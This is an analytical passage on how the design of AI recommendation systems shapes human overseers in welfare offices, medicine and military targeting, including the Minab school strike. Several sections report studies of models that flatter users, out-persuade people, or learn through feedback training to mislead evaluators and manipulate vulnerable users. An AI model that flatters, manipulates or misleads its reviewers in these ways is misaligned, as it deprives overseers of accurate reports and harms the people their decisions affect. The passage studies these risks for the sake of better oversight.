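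A system that drafts text can also make a new proposal after each refusal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agenda setter who can keep proposing to a legislature gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings. This should not worry a single overseer who knows what he wants, since he can decline anything he likes less than what he already has. A review panel is more exposed, because different members can vote for each step.

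### One option or several

Offering the overseer more options might give him back some control. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients in difficult written cases. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Some physicians saw the AI's single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without help.

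| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Only the difference between showing a single recommendation and showing options to avoid was statistically reliable, so the experiment does not show that one option is better than several. The results do suggest that a longer list does not protect people from bad advice. Physicians who saw several options picked a listed treatment in 38.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, and they were about as likely to do so when the list was poor. When the AI wrongly advised against a high-quality treatment, physicians chose the treatments it warned against 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without the warning.

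Showing overseers a second option helps only if that option is worth choosing. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that people relied on wrong AI advice about as often with an alternative beside it as without one. This was probably because the alternative was even worse whenever the AI's first suggestion was wrong. A caseworker faces the same problem when a claim should be approved but the only options are to refuse it or to refuse it with a fine.

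### Order and defaults

The order of a long list affects which items people read. The US National Bureau of Economic Research used to email its new working papers each week in an order that was effectively random. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found in *It's Good to Be First* (2017) that the paper at the top was about 30% more likely than others to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. The readers were largely professional economists, and nothing suggested to them that the first paper was the best. The effect may well be larger for a hurried caseworker reading an AI system's ranking, which does suggest that the first option is the best.

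A pre-selected answer can have a bigger effect. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Only 42% chose to donate when the default was not to, while 82% stayed donors when donating was the default, although changing the answer took almost no effort. In a third group, which had to choose with nothing filled in, 79% agreed to donate. The choice was hypothetical and the respondents were not reviewing anyone's file. Still, the third group gives designers an estimate of what people choose without a default. If caseworkers confirm refusals far more often when "refuse" is already ticked than when the field is empty, the pre-selected answer is causing some of those refusals.

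### Gains, losses and risk labels

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked patients, physicians and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried some risk of immediate death but gave a better chance of being alive after five years. One version gave the number of patients out of 100 who would be alive at each stage, and the other gave the number who would be dead. In the first version, 18% of respondents chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. Despite their professional experience, physicians were no less affected by the wording than patients.

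The format of a number also affects decisions. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused, compared with 41% of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit violence. More may have refused in the second case because the wording made them picture twenty violent people.

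Many systems do not show the overseer a probability at all. They show a label such as "high risk", which depends on a cut-off as well as on the case. Suppose the system gives the claimant a 62% probability of being ineligible. Write $L_r$ for the harm of refusing an eligible person and $L_p$ for the harm of paying an ineligible one. Refusal does less expected harm when the probability of ineligibility exceeds

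$$t = \frac{L_r}{L_r + L_p}$$

If the managers consider a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful payment, $t$ is about 0.67, and the claimant's file carries no warning. If they decide after a budget meeting that a wrongful refusal is only one and a half times as bad, $t$ falls to 0.60. Her file is now marked "high risk", with a recommendation to refuse, although her papers are the same. The label looks to the caseworker like a fact about her, but it appeared only because the managers changed how they weigh the two mistakes.

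The label also means something different now. Say 100 files were above the old cut-off, with an average probability of 80%, and the change adds another 100 with an average of 63%. If the probabilities are accurate, 20 of the original 100 "high risk" claimants were eligible, and 57 of the new 200 are. A caseworker who has learned from experience that the label is wrong one time in five will trust it too much. Showing him the probability, the cut-off and the date the cut-off last changed would let him see what had happened. If he still disagreed, he would know that the disagreement was about the relative harm of the two mistakes.

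### When a language model writes the options

A designer of ordinary software sets the order, defaults and wording of the options once, and a tester can inspect them. A language model makes many of these choices again for each file, and it also gives reasons for the option it puts first.

An AI's advice may depend on how the overseer words the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put moral dilemmas to several models from 2024. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. A caseworker who asks "Should we refuse this claim?" and a colleague who asks "Should we pay it?" might get opposite advice on the same file. Newer models may behave differently, but an office can easily check by asking both questions.

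Models also tend to side with the person who is asking. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and placed more trust in the models that gave them. An overseer who tells a model that the claimant seems dishonest may therefore get a well-argued case for refusal and mistake it for independent support.

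The strongest recent evidence on persuasion is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In text conversations about British policy questions, AI systems shifted people's attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses. The comparison with professional fundraisers measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

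The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Length and speed were restricted together, so their effects can't be separated. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener felt lied to.

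These participants were online volunteers with no file to check and no professional duty, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. A caseworker who can check a payslip should be harder to persuade. The effects also faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this matters little when the overseer signs the decision the same afternoon. Limiting the length of an AI-written case for refusal would be a reasonable precaution, though nobody has shown that it works on professional reviewers.

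### What developers tell their models to do

Two large developers have published rules on these matters. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. It also requires that the facts in an answer stay the same however the question is phrased. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning. It also asks the models to give balanced information and use neutral terms on contested questions, and to respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview.

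The evidence of compliance is limited and mixed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become flattering, and admitted that it had no pre-release test for flattery. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that two of its models handled about 95% of paired political requests even-handedly. However, one of those models also did the main grading, and political questions are very different from benefit claims.

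The rules mainly restrain a model from pushing its own view. Both companies let their models write one-sided arguments on request, for example for a lawyer or a debating student. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all argued for the position they were given. So if a benefits office instructs a model to draft the case for the recommended action, the model can give the caseworker a one-sided file without breaking its developer's rules. The office that wrote the instruction is then responsible for balance.

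### Options for commanders

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for commanders within seconds. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* quotes the department's chief AI officer promising to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The system is not meant to select or strike targets by itself.

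A commander thus keeps formal authority over every strike while software drafts the options. Her real authority depends on the same things as in the welfare office. If she rejects all the options, she may lose a target or leave her own troops exposed, so she might approve a strike she would never have proposed. She has more real authority if the options include holding fire or waiting for better intelligence, and if she can change an option without sending it back.

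An overseer can be given too many options to review. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that in a 2025 Air Force experiment, two suppliers' systems produced over 6,000 ranked solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for a single problem. In practice she would choose among the top few, so the system that ranked them would have done most of the selecting.

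The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, whereas at present humans initiate the actions. It also warns against over-reliance on AI and holds commanders responsible for the actions taken. Moving from approval to monitoring would reverse the default, so that if a commander was unsure and did nothing, the action would go ahead instead of being held until she approved it.

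### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes removing the recommendation. He compares two friends, one who always announces the right answer and then justifies it, and one who asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. In the second approach, which he calls *evaluative AI*, the system may help narrow the options, but the person decides which ones to examine, and the system presents the evidence for and against each. Miller intends it for important, fairly rare decisions where someone has time to explore.

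For the welfare claim, such a tool might show that the government's wage record counts against eligibility, that the record is four months old, and that the claimant says she has lost her job since then. The caseworker would consider this evidence without first seeing "refuse" on the screen. Choosing which evidence to show is a separate problem.

Experiments have given conflicting results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who worked from evidence were more accurate and followed wrong advice less often than people who received recommendations, though they rejected correct advice slightly more often. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, and scored them by average squared error, on which 0 is perfect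 and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. People who could open evidence for and against scored 0.23, those with no help 0.20 and those with a plain recommendation 0.173, but these differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

One reason may be that people did not use the evidence. Only 63% of those who had to click to see it opened both sides every time. Kornowicz notes that the earlier experiment displayed some of the evidence from the start. His AI was also not much better than his participants, so they may have had little to learn from its evidence. An office that adopts this approach should probably show both sides without requiring a click.

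Accuracy may not be the only thing that changes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They measured how much evidence people demanded before saying yes:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of real themes that a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false ones, and $Z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower $c$ means the person says yes on weaker evidence. Overall accuracy was similar in every group, but people who saw recommendations had a lower $c$ than people without AI, by 0.19 for a bare recommendation and 0.34 for one with an explanation. People who explored evidence without a recommendation had a $c$ close to that of people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9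 for people given a bare recommendation.

If welfare staff required less evidence to answer yes to "Is she ineligible?", they would wrongly refuse more people and make fewer wrongful payments, though the total number of errors might not change. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but their participants were lay people with varying knowledge of the puzzle, so the claim needs testing on professionals.

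Other evidence favors showing recommendations. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions by trained clinicians, reports that a recommendation that conflicted with a clinician's first idea often prompted a useful second look, and that a summary of the information may not have challenged clinicians in the same way. Without a recommendation, an overseer who is wrong may therefore be less likely to reconsider.

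### A right to amend

In the agenda-setter model, a free right to amend removes the proposer's power completely. The sepsis experiment suggests how professionals use such a right. The physicians could choose any combination of fluids and drugs, so they could adjust a recommendation. When the single recommendation was good, they chose a neighbouring treatment 21% of the time, compared with 49% for unaided physicians. When it was poor, they did so 39% of the time, compared with 26%, though this difference could be due to chance. Those neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think that poor advice prompted physicians to reconsider the patient. But seeing a recommendation also made physicians more likely to choose the AI's exact plan, whether it was good or poor.

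The experiment had no group limited to accepting or refusing, so it does not isolate the value of the right to amend. It also depended on physicians who could work out a treatment unaided, whereas a caseworker who does not know what the claimant earns gains little from being able to enter a different figure.

The option to amend a proposal protects claimants less when amending takes a lot of work. If a caseworker minds rewriting the proposal as much as he minds 5 more weeks of delay for the claimant, he will approve a hold of up to 5 weeks, even when the fallback is 10 weeks. Offices that cannot make amendment easy can still improve the fallback without changing the software, by deciding refused files quickly or paying claimants in the meantime.

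### Whether any presentation can be neutral

Designers can fairly reply to much of this criticism that no display is neutral, since something has to come first on the screen and every risk has to be worded somehow. Ji (2026) goes further in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, arguing that a system which defines need or risk helps determine which futures are open to people at all, so they may have little real choice even when they have plenty of options.

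No presentation is perfect, but some can leave the overseer much less to decide than others. The limit of 3 weeks or 10 in the first example came from the rule on refused files, and no wording would have changed it. An office can measure how much wording matters by sending the same files to two groups of caseworkers, showing one group "62% likely to be ineligible" and the other "38% likely to be eligible", and counting how many decisions differ. If hardly any do, the choice of wording is harmless. If many do, the office can show both figures together and see whether the gap closes.

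The claimant also has an interest in which options the caseworker is shown. Ji objects that debates about oversight concentrate on the official and neglect the person the decision affects. If a refusal letter listed the caseworker's options, the claimant could point out that they did not include a provisional payment.

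## How the data and summaries behind a recommendation are produced

Even if a refusal letter listed all the caseworker's options, the claimant would not learn from it that the office was using a wage she no longer earns. That wage was in her file before anyone wrote the options, and several people handled it before the caseworker saw it. Each of them could have followed the procedure correctly and still passed on the mistake.

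### From the register to the screen

Offices tend to collect the data that is easiest to get. Employers report wages to the tax agency, so a benefits office has a wage figure for almost everyone. No register records that a claimant's sister has stopped helping with the rent, so the caseworker will learn this only by talking to the claimant.

The developers then need a measurable proxy for what the legislators asked about, such as using the last recorded wage to measure need. A bad proxy can do a lot of harm even if every number is correct. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health costs as a proxy for how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on white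 patients with the same needs, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor would not have found the problem by checking the predicted costs against the bills, because the predictions were accurate.

Old data can also mislead an office that monitors its data quality. Suppose a wage register runs four months behind and 2% of workers lose their jobs each month. About 8% of its entries are then out of date, and the data team can correctly call the register 92% accurate. But people apply for income support because they have lost a job, and the register is wrong about everyone who applies within a month of losing one. A caseworker who relies on the 92% figure will trust the register too much when assessing these applicants.

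Scoring removes further detail. Two claimants may each have a recorded wage of €1,400, one from last week's payslip and the other from a four-month-old record. If the model uses the amount but not the date, both get the same score, and the caseworker cannot tell from it which claimant to phone for a current figure. A written summary also loses the date if it says only that the claimant "earns €1,400 a month". The caseworker can recover the date only if the screen links to the original record and his login lets him open it.

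### How true evidence can steer a careful reviewer

All of this can happen without anyone wanting a particular result. But someone who does want one can often get it by choosing what to measure, even if all the evidence is true and the reviewer reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out, but he must report its findings truthfully, and the judge knows how it works.

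If he does not investigate, she acquits everyone, because 30% is below 50%. If he uses a perfect test, she convicts 30%. He does better with a test that gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for a share $x$ of the innocent ones. When the judge sees that result, her belief in guilt is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7x}$$

The prosecutor wants $x$ to be as large as possible without pushing this belief below 50%, which gives $x = 3/7$. Out of 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

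| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's belief in guilt | 50% | 0% |

She convicts 60 of the 100. No test could get the prosecutor more, because the judge's beliefs, averaged over all the results she might see, have to equal the 30% she started with. If she convicts a share $s$ of defendants and her belief is at least $t$ each time, $s \times t$ cannot exceed the prior probability $p$, so

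$$s \le \frac{p}{t} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6$$

The investigation has not made the judge more accurate. She is right about 70 defendants, as she would have been if she had acquitted everyone, but her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people.

A benefits department could do the same by choosing how many months its wage check covers. Suppose 30% of applicants are ineligible, and the caseworker refuses a claim when the applicant is at least 50% likely to be ineligible. A check of the latest month flags people who earn too much now, while a check of the past six months also flags people who have since lost their jobs. If the longer check flags every ineligible applicant and three-sevenths of the eligible ones, half of the flagged applicants are ineligible, so the caseworker refuses all of them, or 60% of claims. He does this even though every flag is accurate and he knows exactly what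 it means.

A higher standard of proof limits this effect. At the 67% threshold from the earlier risk-label example, no choice of evidence can get the caseworker to refuse more than 45% of claims. But caseworkers rarely know how a flag works. One who thinks flags are right four times out of five would refuse all 60 flagged claimants even under the stricter standard.

The model also assumes that the reviewer sees only the evidence the other side has chosen. But a caseworker who can ask the 60 flagged claimants for a recent payslip will refuse the 30 who are ineligible and pay the rest.

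### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility or released its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

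The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that it had gained three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. On 11 March the newspaper reported the military investigation's preliminary findings, citing people briefed on them. According to these findings, officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. Officers are supposed to check old data from the agency against newer imagery, and the investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

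The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst flagged the change in 2019 in an intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds, citing a New York Times report from June, that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with a 2018 commercial image, which NDTV also describes, showing a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Perhaps the officials' images showed the building but nothing that identified it as a school.

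The most important allegation about the commanders' own role is that they bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, which Cohen reported for CNN in July in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as alerts to verify old intelligence again, built into the platform staff use to develop targets. If these accounts are right, showing reviewers the age of the data was not enough, because they could approve a target without checking the data.

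Suspicion soon fell on AI. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that the Maven Smart System, a planning platform made by Palantir, had suggested targets, ranked them by importance and issued coordinates during the planning for Iran. The American version runs partly on Anthropic's model Claude. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets and instead helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

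None of this shows that AI put the school on the list. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades, and that he would be surprised if this site had not already been among them. Officials told The New York Times that the investigators had looked into AI models and other software, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame those who compile target lists from intelligence and satellite photographs. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school.

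Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave Bloomberg a different emphasis, listing overreliance on AI among the causes, along with gaps in information about the site, the compressed schedule and cuts to civilian-protection staff. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises that investigation, reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for data quality or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies.

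Both explanations could be true. People could have left a wrong entry in the database, and officers could then have assumed that the software would catch it. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites people familiar with Palantir's contracts who say that the government is responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, but that users may come to expect more of a system than its contract promises. However, the evidence for overreliance so far is anonymous testimony about an unpublished report. Officers may also have an interest in blaming the software, and Palantir in blaming the data. Nobody has shown that the school would have been spared without Maven.

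An earlier case suggests that old data and misplaced trust are enough by themselves to cause a mistaken strike. In 1999, according to The New York Times, the CIA used outdated maps and gave the military wrong targeting data, and an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

The official findings remain unpublished. A general from outside Central Command investigated the strike, and Central Command received his findings in April. Cohen's sources said that, as of early July, leaders had not ordered a standard in-depth intelligence review of the strike. A US official told him that the investigation needed more time because the failures went back years, and that it was meant to replace that review. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November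 midterms* reported that the defence secretary's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing and that it had no updates.

It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone checked this target before the strike. Albergotti says human reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the final 24 to 48 hours, and could have sent a doubtful one for an automated comparison of old and new satellite images. His military experts did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison. Without it, he writes, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. If CNN's later report of bypassed warnings is correct, at least some of the people responsible did have reason to doubt it.

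### When staff have another source

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better placed to notice bad data. They take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate, using a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from county records to help them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened when a technical fault caused some of the model's inputs to be miscalculated, so that staff saw scores that were too high or too low for some families. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

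Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the caller's account, which the model did not use, and against the family's records. A call-taker who had just heard about a serious injury had reason to doubt a low score, even without knowing about the fault.

The study covered one county and did not assign the faulty scores at random. It also measured the displayed scores' errors against the model's own corrected estimates, which may also have been wrong about a particular child. But the professionals were making real decisions, and on average their departures from the score were related to its errors. Ben, the reviewer in the earlier example, reversed files more or less at random, which would not have produced this relationship.

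The call-takers got their second source as part of their normal work. Central Command's officers would have had to look for a second source, and one of the relevant notes was in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database. Giving officers more discretion would not have brought that note to their attention.

### Summaries of interviews and case notes

A summary can hide information that an overseer is entitled to see. The UK Home Office has tested a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the staff who decide the claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case. A second tool, which searches and summarises policy information about claimants' countries, saved 37 minutes. But the Home Office removed 9% of the interview summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate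 or lacked references to the transcript, and fewer than half of the users surveyed said the summaries gave them the correct information.

The 9% includes only the summaries that someone recognised as faulty. Suppose an applicant mentions, late in a long interview, that the police came to her brother's house after she had fled. A summary can leave this out and still be fluent and true in every sentence. Someone who has not read the transcript cannot notice the omission, so user complaints will not show how often this happens.

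*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often turned a limited finding into a general one, for example by changing "the treatment was effective in this trial" to "the treatment is effective". Their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such broad generalisations, and asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. A summary of a benefits file could similarly change "worked some shifts in March" to "works".

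In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used the case notes of 617 people receiving adult social care in England. He made a copy of each person's notes with the gender changed, then had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men than for women with otherwise identical notes, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. One man's summary described a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the matching summary for a woman called her independent despite her limitations. A manager who allocated care from Gemma's summaries might give the woman less help even while applying the same standards to men and women.

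These changes can influence decisions. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in more than a fifth of cases, and that people were markedly more willing to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than the review itself. The effect may be weaker for caseworkers, who have more reason than shoppers to check what they read, and the models in all three studies are no longer the newest. The difference between Gemma and Llama 3 suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. An office can repeat Rickman's test on its own software by changing one irrelevant detail in a few hundred old files and comparing the summaries.

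### Training on human approval

Developers often train a language model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it gives more of the kinds of answers people rated highly. This could teach a model to write summaries that look right to someone who doesn't have time to check them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported such an effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model's answers were more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

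These figures are now in doubt. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) identified errors in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the errors in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

Some other evidence supports this concern. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the others. OpenAI said that one of the changes behind the flattering version of GPT-4o it withdrew in 2025 was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

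This work gives a public office a reason not to train its summariser on caseworkers' approvals alone, although none of it tested case summaries in such an office. Ratings from staff who have read the transcripts as well as the summaries would be better training data, but they take much longer to collect.

### Opening the source and paying for the time

The most direct protection against bad data and distorted summaries is to let the overseer see the source. A summary can link each statement to the passage it came from, so that a caseworker can check an alarming sentence in seconds. Caseworkers can use these links to find invented or exaggerated statements, but someone has to read the transcript to find facts the summary left out, because those have no links.

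The second source also has to be independent of the first. If the benefits office and the tax agency both copy their wage figures from the same register, the caseworker can't tell from their agreement whether the claimant still has her job. The caseworker could find out from a payslip or a phone call to the employer.

These checks take time, but offices can limit it by choosing which files to check. The Home Office's summaries save an average of 23 minutes per case, or about 38 hours per 100 asylum cases. If 40 of those cases were heading for refusal and staff read the whole transcript before each refusal, they would lose about 15 of those hours. Reading a random fifth of all transcripts would take only about 8 hours and would show how often the summaries are wrong, but it would leave most of the affected applicants unprotected. Reading transcripts only before refusals would leave summaries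 that wrongly favour the applicant unchecked, though an office that considers wrongful refusals much worse may accept this.

In the benefits example, asking each of the 60 flagged claimants for a payslip would take 10 hours at ten minutes per request. This would prevent 30 wrongful refusals, or one for every 20 minutes of work. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If comparing old and new images of each target had also taken ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets before the strikes would have taken about 170 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts.

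## How seeing the AI's answer changes the overseer's judgement

An overseer with the right papers and enough time to read them can still judge them badly because the AI's answer is already on the screen. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules and was told not to look anything up. A quarter worked alone, and the rest saw a chatbot's suggestion next to every question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

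Chatbot suggestions raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 70%. But on the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without a chatbot, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. On the easy ones, which caseworkers got right about 75% of the time without help, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot has to be to do more good than harm. On easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 points and a wrong one took away about 50, so the chatbot would have to be right more than about 80% of the time. On hard questions, where unaided caseworkers were right only 22% of the time, a correct suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one took away about 9, so even a chatbot that was right one time in five would help. The 80% figure is uncertain because only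 four of the 35 questions were easy. Still, an office should probably be most careful about offering AI answers on matters its staff already know well.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. Wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, such suggestions reduced even very experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from 82% to 46%.

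### Anchoring, automation bias, fading attention and self-doubt

Wrong advice can mislead an overseer in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

*Anchoring* is the tendency for a judgement to shift towards a number or answer seen beforehand. Suppose the caseworker in the welfare office would have put a claimant's chance of being ineligible at 30% if he had read her file without seeing the system's estimate. Instead, he sees the system's 62% first, reads the file just as carefully, and settles on 50%. Advice from people can mislead in a similar way. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong diagnostic advice made physicians less accurate whether it appeared to come from an AI or from a radiologist. The obvious remedy is to have the caseworker record his own judgement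 before he sees the system's, which is one form of *cognitive forcing*, a procedure that makes the overseer think before relying on the AI.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a caseworker who sees the recommendation "refuse" might never open the claimant's payslip. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a professional follows wrong advice despite having contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a professional fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Approval procedures do little about omissions, because if the software fails to flag a housing supplement that the claimant could have had, the caseworker has no proposal to review.

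Attention also fades when errors are rare. If a proper check takes 5 minutes and the system is wrong in 10% of files, a caseworker who misses nothing finds an error about every 50 minutes. If the error rate falls to 1%, he finds one about every eight hours. He may intend to check every file and still stop taking in what he reads. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as error rates fall, and that organisations benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. A caseworker who knows that the system does badly on files with recent job losses can concentrate on those.

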